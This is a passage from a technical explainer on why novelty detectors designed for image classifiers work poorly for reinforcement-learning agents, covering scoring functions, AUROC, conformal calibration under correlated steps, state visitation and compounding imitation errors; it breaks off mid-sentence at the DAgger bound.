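# Why per-input novelty detectors from image classification transfer poorly to sequential control

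## How novelty detectors for image classifiers work, and what they assume

A novelty detector scores how much new data differs from a model's training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its purpose is to detect when the model has received something its training did not prepare it for. Researchers also call this task anomaly detection, open-set recognition or, most often, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the "distribution" is the process that produced the training data. Most of the methods were developed for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Nearly all of these are per-input detectors, meaning that the score depends only on the current input.

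Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs would also benefit from such an alarm. Many of them are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and they can fail badly in conditions unlike those of their training. A timely alarm would let a car pull over or hand control back to a person. But detectors borrowed from image classification have worked inconsistently on these agents, and much of the reason is what the detectors compute and the assumptions needed for the result to be meaningful.

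### Score, threshold, alarm

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs many detectors under the same conditions, write the whole recipe in one line. A scoring function S turns an input x into a number, and the detector G compares that number with a threshold λ:

G(x) = 1 (alarm) if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise.

The builder fits S on the training images or derives it from the trained classifier. The builder then runs S on normal images held out from training and sets λ so that only a small share of them, often 5%, score λ or higher. Any later image that does so sets off the alarm. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of novelty, which is a large part of the appeal, because no one can collect examples of everything that might turn up. However, this choice fixes only the false-alarm rate, the share of normal images that set off the alarm. The share of novelties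 the detector misses depends on what those novelties are.

Detectors differ mainly in S. The oldest choice for neural classifiers comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*; *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" as well. A classifier ends by computing a raw number z_c for each class c, and a function named softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

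p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them, and a low maximum suggests novelty, so

S(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x).

The top softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own, because the exponentials turn a small gap between raw numbers into a large gap between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. But a correctly classified digit got a higher top probability than a noise image in about 90% of pairs, so the probability is still useful for ranking inputs.

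Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the score one layer back, to the features φ(x) that the network computes just before its final decision. For each class they average the features of the training images to get a mean μ_c, and they estimate one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

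S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean equals −2 times the log of the probability density at x under that class, up to a constant. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that a Gaussian model with a shared covariance yields a classifier of exactly the softmax form. This only suggests that the features are Gaussian, since other feature distributions can produce the softmax form too. Their experimental results still looked strong. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. A version that also perturbed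 the input slightly and combined several layers detected 96%.

Another family skips the classifier and estimates how typical the input is. A kernel density estimate places a small bump K on each of the n training points x_i and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_i K(x − x_i), with S(x) = −log p̂(x).

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder e that compresses the input and a decoder d that rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild normal data well, so a large rebuilding error suggests something new:

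S(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Density estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs novel inputs too well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that includes both methods, describes these weaknesses alongside the formulas.

### A small worked example

A hypothetical classifier has two features and, for simplicity, a single class. The class mean is (2, 5), and the features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. The Mahalanobis score of an image with features (a, b) is then (a − 2)²/1 + (b − 5)²/4. An image at (4, 5) scores 4. An image at (2, 9) is twice as far from the mean but also scores 4, because the second feature has twice the standard deviation of the first.

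Suppose ten held-out normal images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.1 and 5.2. The builder tolerates one false alarm in ten and sets the threshold λ = 3.5. Five novel images then score 1.6, 2.9, 4.0, 6.5 and 12.0. The detector flags the three that score above 3.5 and misses the other two.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to evaluate the score without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The five novel and ten normal images here form 50 pairs. The novel image at 1.6 scores higher than six normal ones, the one at 2.9 higher than eight, the one at 4.0 higher than nine, and the other two higher than all ten. The novel image therefore scores higher in 43 of the 50 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.86. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives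 1.

A detector with a decent AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If one image in a thousand is novel, a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 can catch 6 of the 10 novel images among 10,000 and raise 999 false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the normal and novel groups differ greatly in size. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank novel inputs as more normal than normal ones. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) hides such reversals by reporting whichever is larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC. The reported value can't fall below 0.5, so a result of 0.51 is no evidence of skill.

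The other common figure, FPR@95, can mean either of two error rates. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, then reports the share of novel images it also accepts, which is a miss rate. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel ones.

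### How well it works on images

The 2016 and 2018 scores are now baselines. OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods and four sets of normal images, and separates "near" novelty, which resembles the training classes, from "far" novelty, such as textures or house numbers. No method is best in every test. On ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, maximum softmax probability reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on near novelty and 0.85 on far. The Mahalanobis score, which did well in 2018, reaches 0.55 and 0.74. Part of the drop may come from stricter testing, because Zhang and colleagues tune on separate validation images and list the 2018 paper among those that chose their settings on test images.

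Detectors based on feature distances have since performed well again. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and versions of the Mahalanobis score that first rescale every feature vector to the same length performed best on six of the eight. Their unusually hard test set consists of 655 ImageNet validation images that human annotators found to belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a photograph of a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". They also compared this set with eleven existing ones on one classifier, at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image. The best detector for each existing set missed between 1.2% (for photographs of plants) and 48.2% of the novel images, and the best detector for the new set missed 65.0%.

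So even without an agent, a per-input detector can miss most novelties if they look enough like the training data. A fair measure of how much worse these detectors do in control should use that lower detection rate as its baseline, not the 96% from 2018. OpenOOD remains the usual test bed, and both Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) rely on it. Detector settings also do not always carry over from one kind of image to another. When *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) added two more image benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444, the comparison required a new search for settings on each benchmark because most of the methods had been tuned on natural photographs.

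### The agent's side

Unlike an image classifier, an agent takes actions that change the world. A standard toy example is a cart that must keep a pole upright. At each time step t, the state s_t consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The agent pushes the cart left or right (the action a_t), receives a reward r_t, and moves to the next state s_{t+1}. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) of the next state given the current state and action, and here they depend on gravity, friction and the weight of the pole. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

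An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the pole falling or the time limit being reached. A clean run is an episode in the training environment with no fault injected. Over many episodes, a policy reaches some states often and others almost never. The state visitation distribution is how often a given policy reaches each state under given dynamics, so it changes when the policy or the dynamics change.

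Often the agent's current observation does not determine the state that matters for what happens next, a condition called partial observability. For example, a still photograph of the pole shows its angle but not which way it is swinging.

When data comes in time steps and episodes, a detector can score more than one observation at once. A transition detector scores a state, the action taken and the next state together, usually by prediction error. This is the distance between the next state that occurs and the one predicted by a dynamics model trained on clean runs. A sequence detector's score depends on a window of steps or on the whole episode so far. Both kinds can be fitted, calibrated and used to flag novelty in the same way as per-input detectors.

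Episodes also make it necessary to distinguish the false-alarm rate per step from the rate per episode, which is the probability that a clean episode contains at least one false alarm. If the rate per step is 1% and alarms at different steps are independent, the rate for a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An operator who stops the machine at the first alarm would then stop most clean runs.

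### Four assumptions

Novelty detectors for image classifiers rely on four assumptions. These assumptions do little harm when the classifier processes unrelated photographs, but all four fail in sequential control.

1. *Inputs are independent draws.* The held-out images predict the future false-alarm rate because future images come from the same source, each one a fresh draw. Independence also tells researchers how far to trust a result: Rozumnyi and colleagues treat each image as a separate coin flip, which gives a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), or 1.95 percentage points for their 655 images. An agent's consecutive observations resemble one another, so 655 steps from one episode carry much less information than 655 unrelated photographs.

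2. *Inputs come from outside the system.* Whatever a classifier answers, the next picture is the same. An agent's policy helps to produce its next observation, as Mittag and colleagues stress, because every action alters the states that follow.

3. *An error belongs to the input that caused it.* Each test photograph has a label, so the classifier is right or wrong about that photograph, and the researcher can check whether the score was high on the pictures it got wrong. A push that seems harmless now may bring the pole down thirty steps later, which leaves no single observation to carry the blame.

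4. *The input contains the evidence of the shift.* Rozumnyi and colleagues admitted a picture to their test set only if annotators agreed on what it showed and that this lay outside the 1,000 classes, so a sharp enough detector has something in the picture to find. A pole leaning three degrees looks the same under normal gravity and under doubled gravity, and the difference appears only in how it falls.

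### "Out of distribution" without labels

Zhang and colleagues define one distribution over inputs and labels as out of distribution relative to another if practically all of its probability lies where the other has practically none. For image classifiers, this means that an input is novel if it belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. A picture of an apple is out of distribution for a classifier trained on aeroplanes, birds and trucks, but a blurry picture of a bird is in distribution, however odd the blur. Researchers call a change in the appearance of inputs a covariate shift and a change in the categories a semantic shift, and the standard task is to detect semantic shifts.

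Reinforcement learning has no such list. Its data consist of states, actions and rewards, and the cart has the same two actions when the pole gets heavier. The problem itself therefore doesn't distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't, and researchers have made that distinction in several incompatible ways. Nasvytis and colleagues recount that Danesh and Fern wrote of "out-of-distribution dynamics" in 2021 and distinguished faults injected into the sensors from faults injected into the dynamics. In 2023, Haider and colleagues reserved "out of distribution" for severe disturbances that change how the environment works. This left no name for corrupted observations, which a lot of earlier work had studied.

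Nasvytis and colleagues try to restore the parallel with image classification by distinguishing sensory anomalies from semantic ones. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, like a covariate shift, while a semantic anomaly changes the dynamics. In their example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, ice on the camera is sensory and ice on the road is semantic. A good detector should catch both. They add that a sensory anomaly may make the environment only partially observable. In their test environments, the type of anomaly depends on when they add noise to the state. Noise added after the environment computes the next step distorts only what the agent observes, whereas noise added before that computation changes what happens.

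A simulator can change the sensor readings and the physics separately, but the two kinds of change are much harder to tell apart in the data a detector gets. A policy that acts on distorted readings chooses different actions and drives the cart into different states, even though the physics has not changed. The transitions between logged observations also differ from those in training, so a faulty sensor can look like changed physics to a transition detector.

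Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that the field has no agreed definition of OOD, and they classify cases differently. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, or one where the outcome is close to random whatever it does. In environment-based OOD execution, the dynamics differ from those in training. Their scheme only partly overlaps with the previous one.

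| Situation | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the camera | Sensory anomaly | Environment-based |
| Stronger gravity than in training | Semantic anomaly | Environment-based |
| Unchanged environment, a state rarely met in training | No category | State-based |
| Unchanged environment, outcome nearly random whatever the action | No category | State-based |

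The last row does not fit easily with the meaning of "out of distribution" in image classification. An agent may have visited a lottery-like state thousands of times in training, which makes that state in-distribution in the ordinary sense. Prashant and colleagues include it because they define an OOD transition by a mismatch between the next state and the one expected from the training dynamics, with a tolerance δ on the probability of a mismatch. Under that definition, "out of distribution" overlaps with "unpredictable". Read literally, the condition would also be met almost everywhere in a continuous state space, where the next state almost never equals the expected one exactly, and in practice their detector uses a calibrated reconstruction error instead. They also count a transition as in-distribution when it is ordinary in itself but leads towards unfamiliar states, so the detector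 may have nothing to flag one step before the agent gets into trouble.

The definition of novelty a benchmark uses affects how well per-input detectors perform on it. A Mahalanobis or density score can detect a state that the policy rarely reached in training from a single observation. If gravity changes, the same score has little to detect until the agent drifts into states it seldom visited before, and a policy that copes well with the new gravity may never reach such states.

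## What theory says about correlated observations

A threshold that suits an image classifier can be unusable for an agent, because the agent receives a new input at every time step. If a detector flags 5% of normal inputs, a clean run of 500 steps produces 25 false alarms on average. This average holds even if the steps are correlated, because expected counts add. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces the average to 5. If the steps are independent, 87% of 200-step clean runs still have at least one false alarm at that rate, as do 99.3% of 500-step runs. Under the same assumption, the per-step rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for 95% of clean 500-step runs to finish without an alarm.

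### Why false alarms come in bunches

Consecutive steps of a real episode are correlated. A cart that has drifted near the end of its track at step 200 is still there at step 201, and its novelty score is still high, so false alarms come in runs. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and runs average ten steps, the five false alarms expected in a 500-step episode equal half a run. If runs begin at random times, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. In the extreme case where the score never changes within an episode, 1% of clean episodes set off the alarm at every step and the rest never do.

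In general, if p_t is the false-alarm probability at step t, then

max_t p_t ≤ P(at least one false alarm in the episode) ≤ Σ_t p_t.

With a false-alarm rate of p_t = 1% at each of 500 steps, the per-episode rate can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the scores are correlated. Lowering the per-step rate to 0.01% guarantees at most 5% per episode under any correlation, but setting that threshold takes about 10,000 clean scores, and the threshold is so high that the detector misses all but large anomalies.

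Correlation also makes it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row. If steps are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that three given steps all raise false alarms is about 1 in 8,000. When steps are correlated, however, one false alarm makes false alarms on the next two steps likely.

### What a single step leaves out

A threshold on single steps also discards evidence. Suppose clean scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean by 0.5 for the rest of the episode. A 5% false-alarm rate per step requires a threshold of 1.645, which a faulty step exceeds only 12.6% of the time. The average of 500 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. The shift is eleven times that, so a detector that averages the scores would almost never miss it. Nasvytis and colleagues criticise per-step rules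 for ignoring the score history, and their own detector keeps a running total.

Averaging gains much less when the scores are correlated. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive process, each score keeps a fraction φ of the previous score's deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise. Scores k steps apart then have correlation φᵏ. The variance of the average of n scores, each with variance σ², is the sum of all their covariances divided by n². There are n − k pairs at distance k, and each counts twice, so

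Var(average) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} (1 − k/n) φᵏ].

If n is large compared with the number of steps over which the correlation dies out, the k/n term hardly matters and the geometric series adds up to φ/(1 − φ). This leaves

Var(average) ≈ (σ²/n) · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n · (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

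Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate their correlated noise with φ = 0.95, which makes the factor 0.05/1.95, or 1/39. For estimating a mean, 500 steps are therefore equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the average is 0.28, so the shift of 0.5 is less than two standard deviations. A single test on the episode's average, with a 5% false-alarm rate per episode, detects the fault a little more than half the time.

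A detector can also detect a fault by comparing consecutive steps. Without a fault, subtracting φ times the previous score from the current one leaves only the fresh noise, whose standard deviation is √(1 − φ²), or 0.31. A fault adds the full 0.5, or 1.6 standard deviations, to this difference at the step where it begins, but only 0.025 at each later step. A sudden fault is therefore most visible at its onset, while a fault that grows slowly, like dust settling on a lens, produces no such jump. A per-input detector scores each observation separately, so it can't average scores over time or compare one step with the next.

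### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Conformal calibration is the usual way to give a threshold a guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes it for prediction intervals, and the same steps work for an alarm. The builder computes scores for n clean cases not used to fit the detector, sorts them, and sets the threshold λ to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. A new clean score then exceeds λ with probability at most α.

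The proof requires only that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among them. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however good or bad the detector is. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies the method to steps taken by language-model agents, uses an equivalent form based on a p-value, roughly the share of clean scores at least as extreme as the new one. The alarm goes off when the p-value falls below the chosen level.

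In the earlier example with ten normal images, the builder tolerated one false alarm in ten and chose λ = 3.5. With the correction, conformal calibration at α = 0.1 sets λ to the ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10th smallest score, 5.2, because ten scores are too few to justify a lower threshold.

Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what can come next. The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, so a recording of a falling pole is easy to tell from the same frames in random order. This is partly because neighbouring steps resemble each other and partly because the observations drift over time. A walking robot, for example, starts from rest, speeds up and settles into a gait, and the detector's scores on clean inputs can change from phase to phase.

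Dependence alone costs surprisingly little if the calibration series is long. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, analyse conformal calibration on one stationary series, meaning a series whose statistics stay the same over time. For a score that uses only the current point, the error rate exceeds α by at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ. Here β(τ) measures how far the series before a gap of τ steps is from being independent of the series after it. If steps 100 apart are practically independent, 10,000 calibration steps keep the excess to about 1 percentage point, but 500 steps allow up to 20. The bound is tight up to a constant factor. A score that looks back over L steps is not exchangeable even when the data are, but this adds only about L/n to the bound.

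*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for Markov chains. It shows that the gap is at most of order √(t_mix · ln n / n), where t_mix is the number of steps the chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution. Keeping only one calibration point in every K, with K chosen well, reduces the order to t_mix/(n ln n). In a simulated autoregressive series with φ = 0.9, the error rate came close to the target as n grew, both with and without this thinning.

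Drift is harder to dismiss. Barber and Pananjady assume a stationary series. Zheng and Proutiere allow the chain to start away from its long-run distribution, but their bound grows with the distance between the starting and long-run distributions. An agent returns to a starting state at every episode, and short episodes may end before it reaches the long-run distribution. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms over all the steps of 500-step clean runs could give 8% in the first 50 steps and 0.2% in the other 450. The operator would then get most of the false alarms at start-up, and the threshold would be higher than necessary for the rest of the run.

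Drift can also mislead researchers who compare a run's later steps with its earlier ones. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a pilot using this within-episode comparison would have shown an AUROC gain ten times larger than the main evaluation did.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured failures of the guarantee on simulated robot tasks. The nominal rate was 10%, but 15.6% of scores exceeded the threshold on standard rollouts (runs of the policy). That share rose to 33.3% when a controller used the score to decide when the robot should replan. Replanning changed which situations the robot scored next, so the calibration scores no longer represented them.

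### Repairs

Steps within an episode depend on one another, but separate episodes from the same environment and policy can be independent. The builder can therefore take the highest score in each of M clean episodes and apply the conformal recipe to these maxima. A new clean episode then contains a false alarm with probability at most δ, however correlated its steps are. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) does this for a robot monitor that scores how well a policy's successive action plans agree. Its score accumulates over time, so the value at the end of each clean run replaces the maximum. Nasvytis and colleagues also calibrate their running total on per-episode maxima.

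Calibrating on episode maxima takes at least 19 clean episodes for a 5% false-alarm rate per episode, and 99 for a 1% rate. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 19 episodes, the threshold is the largest of 19 maxima, and the builder has a 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, chance of unknowingly getting a true false-alarm rate above 10%, twice the promised rate.

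*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) deals with drift by letting the threshold vary over the episode. It computes the average clean score at each time step, then uses held-out successful runs to set a band around these averages that bounds the false-alarm rate for the whole trajectory. It pads runs that end early with their final score. The method still requires exchangeable trajectories, and it works best when the same time step corresponds to the same phase of the task in every run. If a robot pauses for two seconds before grasping a cup, its reaching scores will be compared with the thresholds for lifting.

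Barber and colleagues mention work by Vovk and others on martingale tests, which test exchangeability itself as data arrive. The test works like a series of bets at fair odds. It computes a p-value for each new score against the earlier ones, then multiplies a stake that starts at 1 by a factor such as 0.5/√p. Small p-values increase the stake and ordinary ones shrink it. If the data are exchangeable, no such betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This bounds false alarms over a run of any length, and the stake also accumulates evidence of a small, lasting shift.

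Clean episodes aren't exchangeable either. If the first four steps of a clean run are correlated and each has a p-value of 0.05 against a pool of clean scores, a stake of 1 grows to 25 and triggers a false alarm. The test is better justified with one p-value per episode, but then it takes several episodes to detect a fault, which is little use when a robot is about to fall.

**Weights and a bound without exchangeability.** Barber and colleagues give each calibration point i a weight fixed in advance, so that points likely to resemble the new one count more. They need no assumption about the data, but the false-alarm rate may exceed α by up to

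Σ_i w̃_i · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

Here w̃_i is the normalised weight, R(Z) is the sequence of scores, and Zⁱ is the data after swapping point i with the new point. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. On Australian electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

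For an agent, the bound can guarantee almost nothing. If a step in a smooth trajectory is swapped with one from another moment, the swap is easy to detect, so d_TV approaches 1. Barber and Pananjady raise this objection for time series in general, and their own bound avoids it by removing a block of steps before comparing.

Giving the most recent steps more weight, as one might for electricity demand, would fill the reference set with faulty scores soon after a fault began, and the detector would stop raising alarms. It is safer to use only clean runs and give more weight to steps from the same phase of the episode. Giving weight only to the same time step in each run produces a separate threshold for each step.

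### A worked case: a claimed detection guarantee

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to a transition detector and claim to guarantee the share of novel transitions it catches. Their detector uses conditional variational autoencoders, which compress the next state s₂ into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables and rebuild s₂ from a sample of them. Both steps also take the current state s₁ as input. The action needs no separate input because the policy determines it from s₁. The squared reconstruction error should therefore show how unusual s₂ is after s₁.

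The procedure has four steps.

1. Train N such networks from different random starting weights on transitions in the training environment. They use N = 5.
2. Run the policy for M more steps in the same environment. Each step yields N errors, and all M × N go into one sorted list.
3. Choose δ and set the threshold to the ⌊δMN⌋-th smallest error in the list.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm at a transition if none of its N errors is below the threshold.

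Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ. But at δ = 0.05, about 95% of clean errors lie above the threshold, so a single network would flag about 95% of clean transitions. The detector raises an alarm only when all five networks agree, which reduces the clean alarm rate to between 75% and 95% per step, depending on how often their low errors coincide. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they present the ensemble as a way to reduce false positives.

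As with image classifiers, clean data determine only the false-alarm rate. Getting a detection rate from them requires assuming that faults produce errors at least as large as those on clean data. Many faults do, but a frozen sensor may produce next states that are easier to reconstruct than normal ones. Even with this assumption, the argument guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ only for a single network. Requiring five networks to agree lowers the guaranteed rate to 1 − 5δ, or 75% in this example. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* is more careful and states that no one can guarantee detection without failure data or assumptions about the failures.

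The odd threshold may come from a change of sign. In their background section, Prashant and colleagues use scores where higher means more normal and keep cases above the δ-quantile, which bounds false alarms at δ. A higher reconstruction error means less normal, but the detector still uses the δ-quantile, keeping cases below it. With δ = 0.95, the detector's rule would give at most 5% false alarms per step, and the promised detection rate would fall to 5%.

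The calibration errors aren't exchangeable either. They come from consecutive steps, and the N errors at each step all describe the same transition. With M = 1,000 and N = 5, the 5,000 errors cover only 1,000 transitions. At an autocorrelation of φ = 0.95, these would estimate a mean about as precisely as 26 independent transitions. A long enough calibration run would still make the per-step false-alarm rate roughly right. To control false alarms per episode, the builder could take the smallest of the five errors at each step, find the largest of these values in each clean episode, and calibrate on those maxima.

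Their experiments do not test the guarantee, because they report AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. In each of four simulated environments, they ran 1,000 clean episodes, 500 with randomly perturbed actions and 500 with changed physical parameters, such as gravity between 0.1 and 50 for a pendulum task whose training value was 10. They also compared rarely visited, unpredictable states with familiar ones. The table compares their detector with UBOOD, an older per-input detector that scores how uncertain the agent's value estimates are in the current state.

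| Environment | Rare states: autoencoders | Rare states: UBOOD | Changed parameters: autoencoders | Changed parameters: UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.669 |

On rare states, the per-input detector nearly matches the autoencoders, and on Pendulum it does better. On changed parameters, it does worse than them in every environment and falls below chance on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. On perturbed actions, the detector of Nasvytis and colleagues, which scores a window of states, has a higher AUROC than the autoencoders in three of the four environments.

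Prashant and colleagues also trained the networks to reconstruct the state two steps ahead instead of one. Detection became more accurate but took longer, as expected when a single step provides little evidence.

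## What theory says about a policy that chooses its own inputs

Calibrating on whole episodes gives a valid false-alarm rate only if new clean episodes come from the same environment and policy as the calibration episodes. An alarm can therefore go off when the policy has changed but the environment hasn't. A change in the environment may also go undetected if the policy compensates for it.

### The state visitation distribution

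Let d^t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Its policy π picks action a with probability π(a | s), and the dynamics P then determine the next state s′:

d^{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s d^t(s) Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

The state visitation distribution d_π is the average of the state distributions d^t over the T steps of an episode. Every step multiplies the policy π by the transition probabilities P, so a detector fitted to visited states learns only the combined effect of π and P.

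Suppose a delivery robot is either in the middle of a corridor or against the wall. From the middle, it drifts to the wall with probability 0.2 per step. At the wall, its policy steers back 90% of the time, and steering back works 80% of the time, so the robot leaves the wall with probability 0.72 per step. In the long run, it spends 0.2/(0.2 + 0.72), or 22%, of its time there. If worn wheels reduce the success rate of steering to 50%, the robot leaves with probability 0.45 and spends 31% of its time at the wall. With good wheels and a retrained policy that steers back only 56.25% of the time, both numbers are the same as with worn wheels. A detector that scores only the robot's position therefore can't distinguish worn wheels from the new policy.

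Scoring pairs of consecutive positions doesn't help either, since the probability of leaving the wall is 0.45 in both cases. A transition detector that also takes the action as input can distinguish the two cases, because steering back now works 50% of the time in one and still works 80% of the time in the other.

### Which runs count as normal

A detector needs normal data, which can come from more than one source. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the agent learns. Since the policy changes throughout training, the buffer mixes the behaviour of many past policies. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between training the detector alongside the agent and training it afterwards on new runs of the finished policy. In the first case, the detector has to handle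 an agent that is still learning. The second requires extra runs, and it is unclear how many are enough.

Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to 30 clean episodes of the finished policy rather than to the buffer from training. Their policy for landing a simulated spacecraft trained for 210,000 steps with a buffer that had room for 100,000, so it could hold roughly the last half of training.

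Whether a detector flags a state as novel can depend on whether it was fitted to the buffer or to runs of the finished policy. Suppose the finished policy filled four-fifths of the buffer and is close to crashing on 0.1% of its steps, while older policies filled the rest and were close to crashing on 10% of theirs. Near-crashes then make up 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.1%, of the buffer, which is about twenty times their share in runs of the finished policy. A detector fitted to those runs may flag a near-crash as novel when one fitted to the buffer does not.

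Both verdicts can be reasonable. The finished policy learned from those near-crashes and may know how to recover, so the buffer is the better record of where the policy has experience. Runs of the finished policy are more useful for detecting changes since deployment, but they go out of date whenever the developer updates the policy, because a better policy may visit new states in an unchanged environment. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by freezing each policy, then refitting and recalibrating every detector for it.

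### How small errors compound

The best-known theory of a policy that changes its own test data comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that researchers usually treat this as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption fails here because the learner's actions affect which inputs it sees next.

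Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps. For a learner π̂ and an expert π*, the guarantee is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

While the learner has matched the expert at every step, it is in a state the expert could have reached, where its error rate is known. If that rate is ε at every step, the chance of at least one error in the first t steps is at most tε. After an error, the learner may be in a state the recordings don't cover, so the worst case is the maximum loss of 1 at every later step. Summing tε over all T steps gives an expected total loss of at most about T²ε/2. If errors cluster early in the episode, the total can be closer to T²ε.

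For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100, the highest total cost possible, so the bound is uninformative. If slips are independent and each one ruins the rest of the episode, the expected extra cost is Σ_t (1 − 0.99ᵗ), or about 37. If each slip affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 1. Over ten steps, the same two calculations give 0.53 and 0.1, so compounding matters much more in long episodes.

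Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. His formula gives 29 expected mistakes for ε = 0.01 and T = 100. This is lower than 37 because a second slip in his example cancels the first.

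**What an expert changes.** Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs the current learner, records the states it reaches, asks the expert for the right action in each of them, adds these answers to the training data and retrains, many times over. If the learner ends up with error rate ε on the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

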